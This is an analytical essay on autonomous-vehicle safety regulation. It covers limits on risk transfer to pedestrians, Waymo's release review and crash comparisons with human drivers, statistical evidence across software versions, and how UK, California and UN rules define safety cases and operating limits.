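A limit on patterns of incidents can be harder to apply. Koopman and Widen, for example, find the cluster of fire department reports from San Francisco's Tenderloin district concerning, and they note that the companies kept testing there. But they also acknowledge that the district is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. Robotaxis would therefore meet more fire engines there even if they behaved the same everywhere.

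The Tenderloin had 11 of the 74 incidents, or 15%. If it also accounts for 15% of the city's emergency calls, the cars are no worse per call there than elsewhere. They would then meet a constraint on incidents per call, but might not meet one on incidents per resident. Koopman and Widen don't give the number of calls, so the figures don't show whether the cars performed differently there. The figures do justify an investigation, and perhaps a lower limit for a place where a late ambulance is likely to matter more often. Keeping the cars out would protect emergency crews but deny residents the service.

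### The lives lost by waiting

The most serious objection to these constraints is that they can increase total deaths. Suppose design A is ready now, but its maker needs three years to fix the problem with pedestrians. If the regulator makes everyone wait, human drivers will kill 300 people in that time, whereas design A would have killed 150. Waiting would save 60 pedestrians, but 210 other people would die who would have lived if design A had been deployed. Their families could reasonably ask why the regulator gave the distribution of deaths more weight than the total.

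Most people who walk to the shops also ride in cars, so pedestrians are not a fixed class of people. If everyone in the region walked and rode in the same proportions, design A would cut each person's annual risk of death from one in 20,000 to one in 40,000. Everyone would be safer overall, even though walking had become more dangerous, and the German commission's comparison with vaccination would then support releasing the car. The commission says introducing automated driving may be ethically mandatory if it can reduce harm.

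Human driving would not meet the constraints either. Societies license 18-year-olds and tolerate a great deal of speeding, so a regulator who rejects design A leaves in place a more dangerous system that never had to pass the same test. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, which they credit with popularising the view that a 10% improvement on human drivers is enough to justify deployment.

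Koopman's main reply is that the public will not accept such a car. He imagines that automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He expects these deaths to dominate the news, and a backlash could prevent the technology from saving anyone. This political prediction does not show that the public would be right. The example also combines children, speeding and red lights, so it is hard to tell how much of the outrage comes from risk transfer.

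The unfairness is clearer in another of his examples, where well-off passengers face no risk in their robotaxis while the risk to poorer people on foot triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died in 2022, so tripling that number would give roughly 22,600 deaths, still far below 40,000. The argument that everyone gains does not work here, because some people never ride in the cars. In the region with two million people, design A would raise the risk to somebody who only walks from about one in 100,000 to one in 50,000 without giving them any benefit.

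In practice, regulators rarely have to choose between releasing a car everywhere and banning it. Suppose half of design A's benefit to other road users comes on motorways, where almost nobody walks. Releasing it only there would save 35 lives a year and add no pedestrian deaths. The constraint would then save 15 fewer lives a year than a full release, instead of 50 fewer. The forecast of 50 lives saved is also uncertain before release, because deaths are too rare for early road records to confirm it, but engineers can often see in tests that a car behaves badly near pedestrians.

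These replies reduce the harm done by the constraints but do not eliminate it. The case for releasing design A is strong if a partial release is impossible, the benefit is well established and nearly everyone shares in it. A team that adopts a constraint on risk transfer should therefore estimate how many lives would be lost because of it and put that number in the safety case, so that whoever insists on the constraint has to justify those deaths. So far the dilemma is hypothetical, at least for Waymo, which reports fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have.

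### How Waymo decides on a release

Companies already apply several criteria together. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to show that a car is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review each release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, with fixes for those above a risk target |
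| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what effect |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests, and the risk from any that do not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with an adjusted human benchmark |
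| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, including delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Results in test scenarios and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
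| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New dangers in service, with the option of suspending all or part of it |

The list is much broader than positive risk balance, which Koopman and Widen describe as the main criterion in Waymo's public messages. Favarò and colleagues consider both total harm and good behaviour in individual events, and call having to pick one a "false choice". The list also includes impeded progress, which covers some of the blocked streets that an injury-only list of losses would miss.

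The owner of each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects it. The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather. Like confining design A to motorways, these restrictions limit the harm if the board's forecast is wrong.

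Outsiders cannot tell how strict the method is, because the paper contains no targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. They also reject a formal veto for any one criterion. A single event can block a release, and has done so, but the board, whose voting members all work for Waymo, normally weighs all twelve criteria together in a qualitative judgment. Koopman's rule would disqualify design A because of its pedestrian deaths. Waymo's review of vulnerable road users should also flag the problem, but the board could in principle decide that the other results outweighed it.

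The model driver in the collision tests is never impaired and is always watching the conflict, so it sets a stricter standard than an average human driver would. Koopman finds the model too simple because it reacts only once a conflict is visible. A careful driver who sees children playing beside the road, for example, slows down before any of them moves toward it.

### Britain's draft principles

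The British government has tried to describe such a driver. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, the Department for Transport proposed ten principles for deciding whether a car can drive itself safely. The car should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
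6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The draft sets the standard as "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the act permits. Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low for machines that never get tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard and that a draft UN regulation uses the same one. It also argues that a stricter British rule would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

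The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to test whether a car meets one, and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise the car. The department assumes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That does not follow if the cars share a rare fault that no test of behaviour has triggered, so the annual fleet review that the act requires will have to detect such faults.

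Principle 6 addresses risk transfer and includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Design A's doubling of pedestrian deaths would surely count as disproportionate, but an increase from 20 to 22 might not, and the draft does not specify what the increase must be in proportion to. A maker could argue that two more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 50 fewer deaths overall.

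The government's earlier promises were firmer. Its notes on the bill had described a principle to ensure that automated vehicles do "not adversely impact vulnerable road users", according to the road-safety advisory council PACTS (2024). The consultation paper itself explains that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, which would also rule out the 22 deaths. Even then, the principle would not be a hard limit, because the minister need only have "particular regard" to the principles when assessing a car.

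In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise other weak wording. Under principle 6 a car should "seek to minimise" risk, but they would require active steps to minimise it. They also think principle 7's requirement to be "considerate" around vulnerable people falls short of what a careful and competent driver does. Industry groups are happier with the draft. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports it as a sensible foundation, and techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* backs it but asks for flexible application and more guidance.

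The principles are not final. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the National Law Review, and in October techUK reported that the department still had to analyse the responses. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the statement. Until they do, the minister cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle under the act.

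## Using road records as evidence while the software changes

Once a team has set its limits, it has to show that its cars stay within them. The most direct evidence is how far the cars have driven and how many people they have hurt. But deaths are so rare that even a long record proves little about them, and each new software release makes it unclear whether the older miles still count as evidence.

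### What a record without deaths proves

Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of causing a death in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is nearly e^(−*rn*). If it does drive *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is the *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *rn* must be about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

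If the true rate were higher than 3/*n* per mile, a clean record of *n* miles would occur less than 5% of the time. The calculation ignores everything engineers knew about the car before it drove, so it does not establish a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used this reasoning to work out how much test driving would show that automated cars are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there were a single death, they would need to drive about 435 million miles.

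Showing that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries can be studied over fewer miles because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate is no higher.

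Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. After release, Waymo's fleet of more than 4,000 robotaxis added about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the formula assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, and any software update in those 16 months could change it.

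### One record and five versions

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, using five successive versions of its software, and 20 million of those miles were on the current version. The upper limit on the death rate is 3 per 100 million miles if all the miles count, but 15 per 100 million if only the current version's miles count.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a US rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The pooled limit is therefore more than twice the human rate, and the limit for the current version is more than ten times the human rate.

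A very safe car would produce the same record, so neither limit means that the car is dangerous, but a dangerous car might produce it too. A version that killed five people per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate, would have a 37% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death. Human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, would have a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death.

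The older 80 million miles can count in full only if the safety case includes an argument that the current version is no more dangerous than its predecessors. Retraining a network can alter behaviour that engineers did not mean to change, so testing only the intended changes is not enough. Developers could make a more convincing argument by running the old and new versions through the same large set of recorded and simulated scenes and explaining every case in which the new one does worse.

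The driving conditions and the way of counting must match as well. If the current version also drives on freeways, miles from city streets are not evidence of how it performs there. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for the crash reports it requires, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that date may only reflect the new rule.

The maker should also decide which miles to count before it knows the results. If it counts an old software version's miles as long as they pass without a death, but drops them after one on the grounds that it has since fixed the software, its record will make its cars look safer than they are. It should count both the miles and the deaths from an old version, or leave out both.

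Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest putting a simple conventional safety system behind the learned software. If this backup catches most of the software's mistakes, the risk of the whole car may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new version makes different mistakes, which the backup may be worse at catching.

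### Giving older miles partial credit

Bayesian methods let an assessor give older miles partial weight, instead of crudely treating them as either fully valid or worthless. The assessor starts with beliefs about the car, based on its design and earlier tests, and updates them with the driving record. Ordinarily the assessor must first assign a probability to every possible death rate, and when nobody has died, the answer depends heavily on those probabilities.

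Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable answer consistent with those beliefs. In one example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road driving that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The car then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the car needs 476 million.

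They then ask how far a new version must drive if the old one has already covered those 69 million miles. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That last figure is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding target, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

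We can also apply their formula to the five-version fleet by treating the four older versions as one. The table shows the assessor's confidence that the current version is at least as safe as human drivers were in 2013.

| Belief that the older versions are 100 times safer than human drivers | Belief that the current version is no worse | Confidence before any driving | Confidence after 100 million miles without a death |
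|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| 50% | 99% | 49% | 73% |

In the top row, confidence is 89% before the cars have driven at all. The current version's own 20 million miles raise it to 91%, and the older miles raise it to 95%. A reviewer who sees "95%" in a safety case should therefore spend more time on the starting beliefs than on the mileage. One way to check those beliefs is to look at the maker's release history. If two of its last 50 releases turned out to be more dangerous than the versions they replaced, it would be hard to justify 99% confidence that the next one won't be.

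After a death, the method also requires more miles than a standard Bayesian calculation. With the same 90% starting belief and one death on the record, Zhao and colleagues find that a car would need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. A standard calculation with no strong starting belief would require 1.15 billion.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to a change in driving conditions. Its example is a car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city, with the same software. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves extending this model to software updates for future work.

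Road records are useful as evidence only if they are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. It therefore seems wise to log the software version, the conditions and the type of failure from the start, since nobody can reliably add them years later.

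### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

The road record is long enough to compare autonomous vehicles' injury rates directly with those of human drivers. Nearly all of the evidence concerns Waymo, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have published two peer-reviewed comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results of the first, in which the cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police over 7.1 million driverless miles. The later study covers 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that study's headline reductions as 85% for suspected serious injuries and 92% for pedestrian crashes.

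The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. These include many trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage, that no human driver would report. After removing duplicates, the researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 78% of the 736 relevant crashes would not have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the rest, which the researchers compared with about 900,000 involvements of human drivers in police-reported crashes.

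The table sets their results beside the figures that Waymo publishes for its driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Source and driverless miles | Human comparison group | Outcome | Crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | All drivers in the same urban areas, without freeways | Crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 and 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
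| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | As above | Crash with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 and 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Passenger vehicles on similar roads, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | As above | Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are approximate and allow only for chance variation in its own crash counts, about 183 crashes with an injury and three with a serious injury or death. They don't include error in the human comparison rate, which could matter more.

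Some results were weaker than the averages. Teoh and colleagues found no clear difference in crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three, and the interval runs from 62% fewer than human drivers to nearly four times as many. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though it drove few miles there. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

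### Whether the comparison is fair

The choice of streets greatly affects the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most time. The lower figure covers the whole urban area, including much quieter places. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. The second comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo, because its count includes slight injuries that the police would never hear about. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than either benchmark, but a safety case that quotes a percentage needs to explain where its benchmark came from.

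Some differences remain even after weighting. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's caveats that its areas get practically no snow and that the comparison does not match the time of day. Results from those streets are weak evidence of how a new service would perform in Minneapolis in January.

Part of the gain could also be a "risk subsidy" from newer cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the results mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims, reported in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), answers much of this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer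 than drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance. However, the study does not compare Waymo with the careful and competent drivers of the British standard.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, which makes them look safer than they are. By a federal estimate, 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, and Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark to account for them. This national estimate may be wrong for a particular city, but without any adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. Waymo does not adjust its benchmark for serious injuries in this way.

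Teoh and colleagues instead left out Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported. They acknowledge that this judgment is subjective, especially since companies redact many of the crash descriptions. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to report, compared with 68% of those they judged clearly reportable. The researchers counted every crash they rated "maybe" against the automated cars.

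Empty cars are a less obvious source of bias. A human-driven car always has somebody in it who could be hurt, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty robotaxi. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the occupied cars' did, and if crashes of unknown severity count as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's injury rate would be about two-thirds below the human rate instead of 81% below it. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, but extra traffic from empty cars could reduce or reverse it.

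Crash counts also leave out losses that occur without a crash, such as delays to fire engines, though this does not make the injury figures wrong. According to Infobae, Koopman warns that safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down unusual failures and traffic jams.

The comparisons provide the least evidence about deaths. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in none, but average human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same result. Clubic notes that even with 271 million miles, Waymo does not have enough data to report fatal crashes separately.

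The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a large fall in deaths plausible, but only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is about the same for a computer driver as for people. A rare software fault at high speed could raise that ratio. Most of the record comes from city streets rather than freeways, so it would be of little help in finding such a fault.

Waymo's published totals also combine years of software releases, so they describe an average of past versions, not the one on the road today. However, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate at 1.75 reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, while the service was growing fast. A run of results like that supports the belief that Waymo's new releases are usually no worse than the old ones, which a maker needs to believe in order to use older miles as evidence for new software. It doesn't support the same belief about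 another company's releases, which may be less reliable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports to NHTSA and compares the mix of crash types, but without mileage it cannot show how often any of them crash.

Waymo also now drives enough miles to check a single release directly. If one version ran on every car for a month, the fleet would drive about 17 million miles. It would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's past rate and about 64 at the human benchmark, so a release that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would be obvious well before the month ended. But a fault that killed one extra person every 100 million miles, enough to nearly double the human death rate, would have an 84% chance of killing nobody that month.

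## Writing the safety case when no driver enforces the operating limits

A driving record is evidence only about the conditions in which the cars have driven. If a maker confines its robotaxis to dry weather and light rain, even 100 million miles show little about how the cars would handle a cloudburst that starts halfway through a trip. A human driver would slow down and perhaps pull over. A robotaxi has no driver, so the maker has to show in the safety case that the car will do this itself, but the usual definition of a safety case doesn't clearly require that.

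### Claims, arguments and evidence

The argument in a safety case is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support a claim. If a maker claims that its car brakes for pedestrians at night and cites 500 night tests with dummies, it also has to show that the dummies look like people to the car's sensors and that the test track resembles the city's streets.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses it for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The paper's top claim concerns a truck that leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

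| Element | Shape | Example from the truck's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue from monitoring the conditions and enforcing a response |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Evidence that the truck carries out the stopping manoeuvre |
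| Undeveloped goal | Diamond under the rectangle | The truck reads the conditions correctly (nothing supports this yet) |

Arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, so a reviewer can follow any branch down to its evidence or to a diamond.

In this example, Loba and colleagues start from a general template with two claims under the strategy. The truck must correctly determine the road type, snowfall and other conditions, and it must recognise from them that it has left its ODD. When they adapt the template to the trucks, they add a third claim, that this recognition triggers a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the truck to a minimal risk condition. A truck that recognised it had left its ODD but kept driving could have satisfied both original claims, and Loba and colleagues acknowledge that the template should have included the third.

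A team can also write the safety case too late. Loba and colleagues find that car makers commonly treat it as something to finish after the design work. They cite Hobbs and colleagues' observation that ISO 26262 lends itself to this reading, whereas a team could read UL 4600 as an instruction to base the whole development on the safety case. Engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. If they tested only inside the ODD, they may discover just before release that they have no evidence about what happens when the car leaves it, and that the car has no sensor that can measure rain.

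Waymo published its own framework, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, in 2023. Its top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it sorts hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle and its systems, the car's behaviour on the road, and the running of the service. A cloudburst can create hazards in all three, because water may get into a sensor, the car may drive too fast for the visibility, and staff may have to recover dozens of stranded cars. Waymo also has reviewers assess how credible the arguments and evidence are. The twelve release criteria described earlier define what the top claim means in practice.

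### Five wordings of one definition

Most definitions of a safety case resemble the one in Britain's Defence Standard 00-56. California's version appears in the state DMV's *Express Terms*. Before adopting it on 28 April 2026, the department removed the word "completed" because manufacturers must keep refining a safety case throughout the system's life.

The new UN rules also require a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must use it to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the goal as freedom from unreasonable risk.

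| Text | The case must be | It must show that | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Standard 00-56 (2017) | "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" | the system "is safe" | "for a given application in a given operating environment" |
| UL 4600 (2023) | "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" | the system "is safe" | "for a given application in a given environment" |
| Koopman and Widen (2024) | "compelling, comprehensible, and sound" | "safety engineering efforts have ensured" that the system meets its safety constraints | No limit |
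| California (2026) | "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" | "safety engineering efforts have ensured" that the system poses no unreasonable risk of certain harms | No limit in the definition, but makers must describe the ODD |
| UN rules (2026) | Made up of claims, arguments and evidence | the system poses no unreasonable risk and matches a competent and careful driver | Systems with a defined ODD, including what they do on leaving it |

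In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The argument "The car detects all heavy rain, and it stops whenever it detects heavy rain, so it stops in all heavy rain" is valid even if the detector misses half the storms. The standards probably use "valid" in its everyday sense, so changing it to "sound" may make little difference in practice.

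The phrase "safety engineering efforts have ensured" matters more because it means a maker could not meet this definition with mileage alone. A car with a spotless record and no hazard analysis might be safe, but its maker could not show that engineering had made it so. Koopman and Widen say in their notes that they want more than "brute force" testing.

Koopman and Widen dropped the environment clause because an automated driving system (ADS) has no human operator to keep it inside its ODD.

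### What California requires

California's definition shares the phrase "safety engineering efforts have ensured" with Koopman and Widen's. Koopman had put a draft of their definitions in the public domain, so the California DMV or someone who commented on its rules probably took the phrase from that draft. In explaining the definition, the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) credits only stakeholders' comments and industry best practice.

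The state did not adopt Koopman and Widen's main idea, the set of safety constraints. Its definition covers only the risk of accidents, deaths and new or worsened injuries, so a safety case could satisfy it without a separate limit on shifting risk to pedestrians. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the department a lot of discretion.

Makers must describe 14 elements in a safety case:

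- **The vehicle and its use:** the intended service, including its expected fleet size and likely hazards; the ODD; the system's design; and how the ADS fits into the base vehicle.
- **Development:** verification and validation, the safety management system, and cybersecurity.
- **People:** the system's communication with people, its interactions with first responders, and the prevention of misuse.
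- **Operation:** fleet maintenance, remote operations, incident response, and what happens after a crash.

For remote operations, a maker has to give the average and maximum delay between the car and the remote assistant, and describe how it tested whether the service can cope with those delays. It must also explain how its evidence covers functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety.

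The topics of ODD, remote operations, first responders and misuse apply only to driverless testing and deployment. Presumably a test driver, when there is one, is expected to handle them. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, a safety case can likewise assign enforcement of the ODD to a human operator where appropriate.

However, the list of elements includes the ODD only as a heading and does not require the maker to explain how the car detects that it has left the ODD. Elsewhere, the rules define fallback to include the response to leaving the ODD. A maker must also test its cars in controlled conditions that simulate each intended ODD before testing on public roads, but it could meet this requirement without simulating an exit. The absence of the environment clause helps here, because a maker cannot answer a question about sudden rain by saying that its safety case covers only dry roads.

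The state's mileage requirement adds little evidence about exits from the operating limits. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), the minimum before driverless commercial service is 100,000 miles for light vehicles. If a car injured nobody in those miles, the 95% upper limit on its injury rate would be 30 injuries per million miles, about 39 times the reported human rate in 2013. The car might also drive few of those miles in heavy rain.

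Some commenters objected that the requirement goes further than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600. Inside Global Tech reports that the department rejected these concerns. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so makers should state which standards, methods and best practices they applied. To limit the burden, the department required makers to describe how the evidence supports the case instead of providing all the evidence.

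The objection is correct about the definition. UL 4600 defines a safety case in one sentence, whereas California adds its list of contents. But the rest of UL 4600 covers most of the same topics, and it goes further than California by counting damage to property and the environment as losses. The legal effect has changed most. For nearly a decade, US regulators had encouraged makers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which tended to be high-level descriptions of their products. In California, a maker now needs a safety case to get a permit.

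### The UN regulation

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two parallel texts because countries take part under two treaties. The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which the EU, Japan, South Korea and others recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it binds the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, China and Canada, must make national rules to give it effect. A member that finds it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

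The binding text is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027, and it will enter into force on the day of its adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance on interpreting the regulation, so the first manufacturers to apply may have to write their safety cases without that guidance.

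The automated driving rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A maker has to support its safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests. The rules cover both cars that hand control back to a person and cars that never do.

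They apply to systems with a defined operational design domain (ODD), but also cover what happens when a car leaves it. A proposal from the engineering society SAE, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), explains that a vehicle that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location while complying with traffic rules. Another proposal for the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors run confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

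The UN text is less specific about the stop itself. It sets out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the text does not specify how the car gets there or what state it should end up in. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but a car could meet both conditions in the middle of a junction.

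### Whether a safety case needs bounds

A safety case without bounds may be impossible to prove. Koopman and Widen write that safety must be assured "regardless of the real-world environment". Taken literally, that includes tornadoes, collapsed bridges and events nobody has thought of. Loba and colleagues call the road an "open context", an environment that engineers cannot fully specify when they design the system. A reviewer could always name another condition that the maker had not tested. The maker might respond by writing claims so vague that no test could contradict them.

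*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes how a defined operational design domain (ODD) limits the scope of safety cases and tests, which makes realistic validation possible. For example, a team that must show that its car works at up to 50 km/h in up to 10 mm of rain an hour knows which tests to run.

But a safety case confined to the ODD can omit most of the risk. Suppose a robotaxi causes one severe injury per 20 million hours inside its ODD, and heavy rain puts it outside the ODD once every 500 hours. In one of every 1,000 exits it fails to respond and drives on, and one in 20 of these failures severely injures somebody. Exits then cause one severe injury per 10 million hours, twice the rate inside the ODD, so the safety case would cover only a third of the total.

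The maker could make its figures look better by narrowing the ODD. If the ODD excluded moderate rain, the rate inside it would probably fall, but the car would leave the ODD more often.

*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* accepts that the safety case can be limited to the ODD if the system has strategies for staying inside the ODD throughout its operation. That condition is reasonable, but a storm can put a car outside its ODD, so the case also has to cover the time between the start of the storm and a safe stop.

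The best answer may be to keep the bounds but widen them. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance* distinguishes the ODD from the broader *operational domain* that contains it. A team could define its "given environment" as this broader domain, for example one city throughout the year, with all the weather in its 30-year records. It would then claim that the car drives acceptably inside the ODD, and that elsewhere in the domain it detects that it is outside the ODD and stops acceptably. Both claims can be tested, and the second covers sudden rain.

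The safety case would still not cover a flood worse than any on record. For such events, a maker can offer only general defences, such as slowing down whenever the sensors disagree. Koopman and Widen seem to accept something like this, since they require a car to react "in some reasonable way" when it is outside its intended environment. A sensible reading of their definition requires a tested response to foreseeable departures from that environment and a general fallback for the rest.

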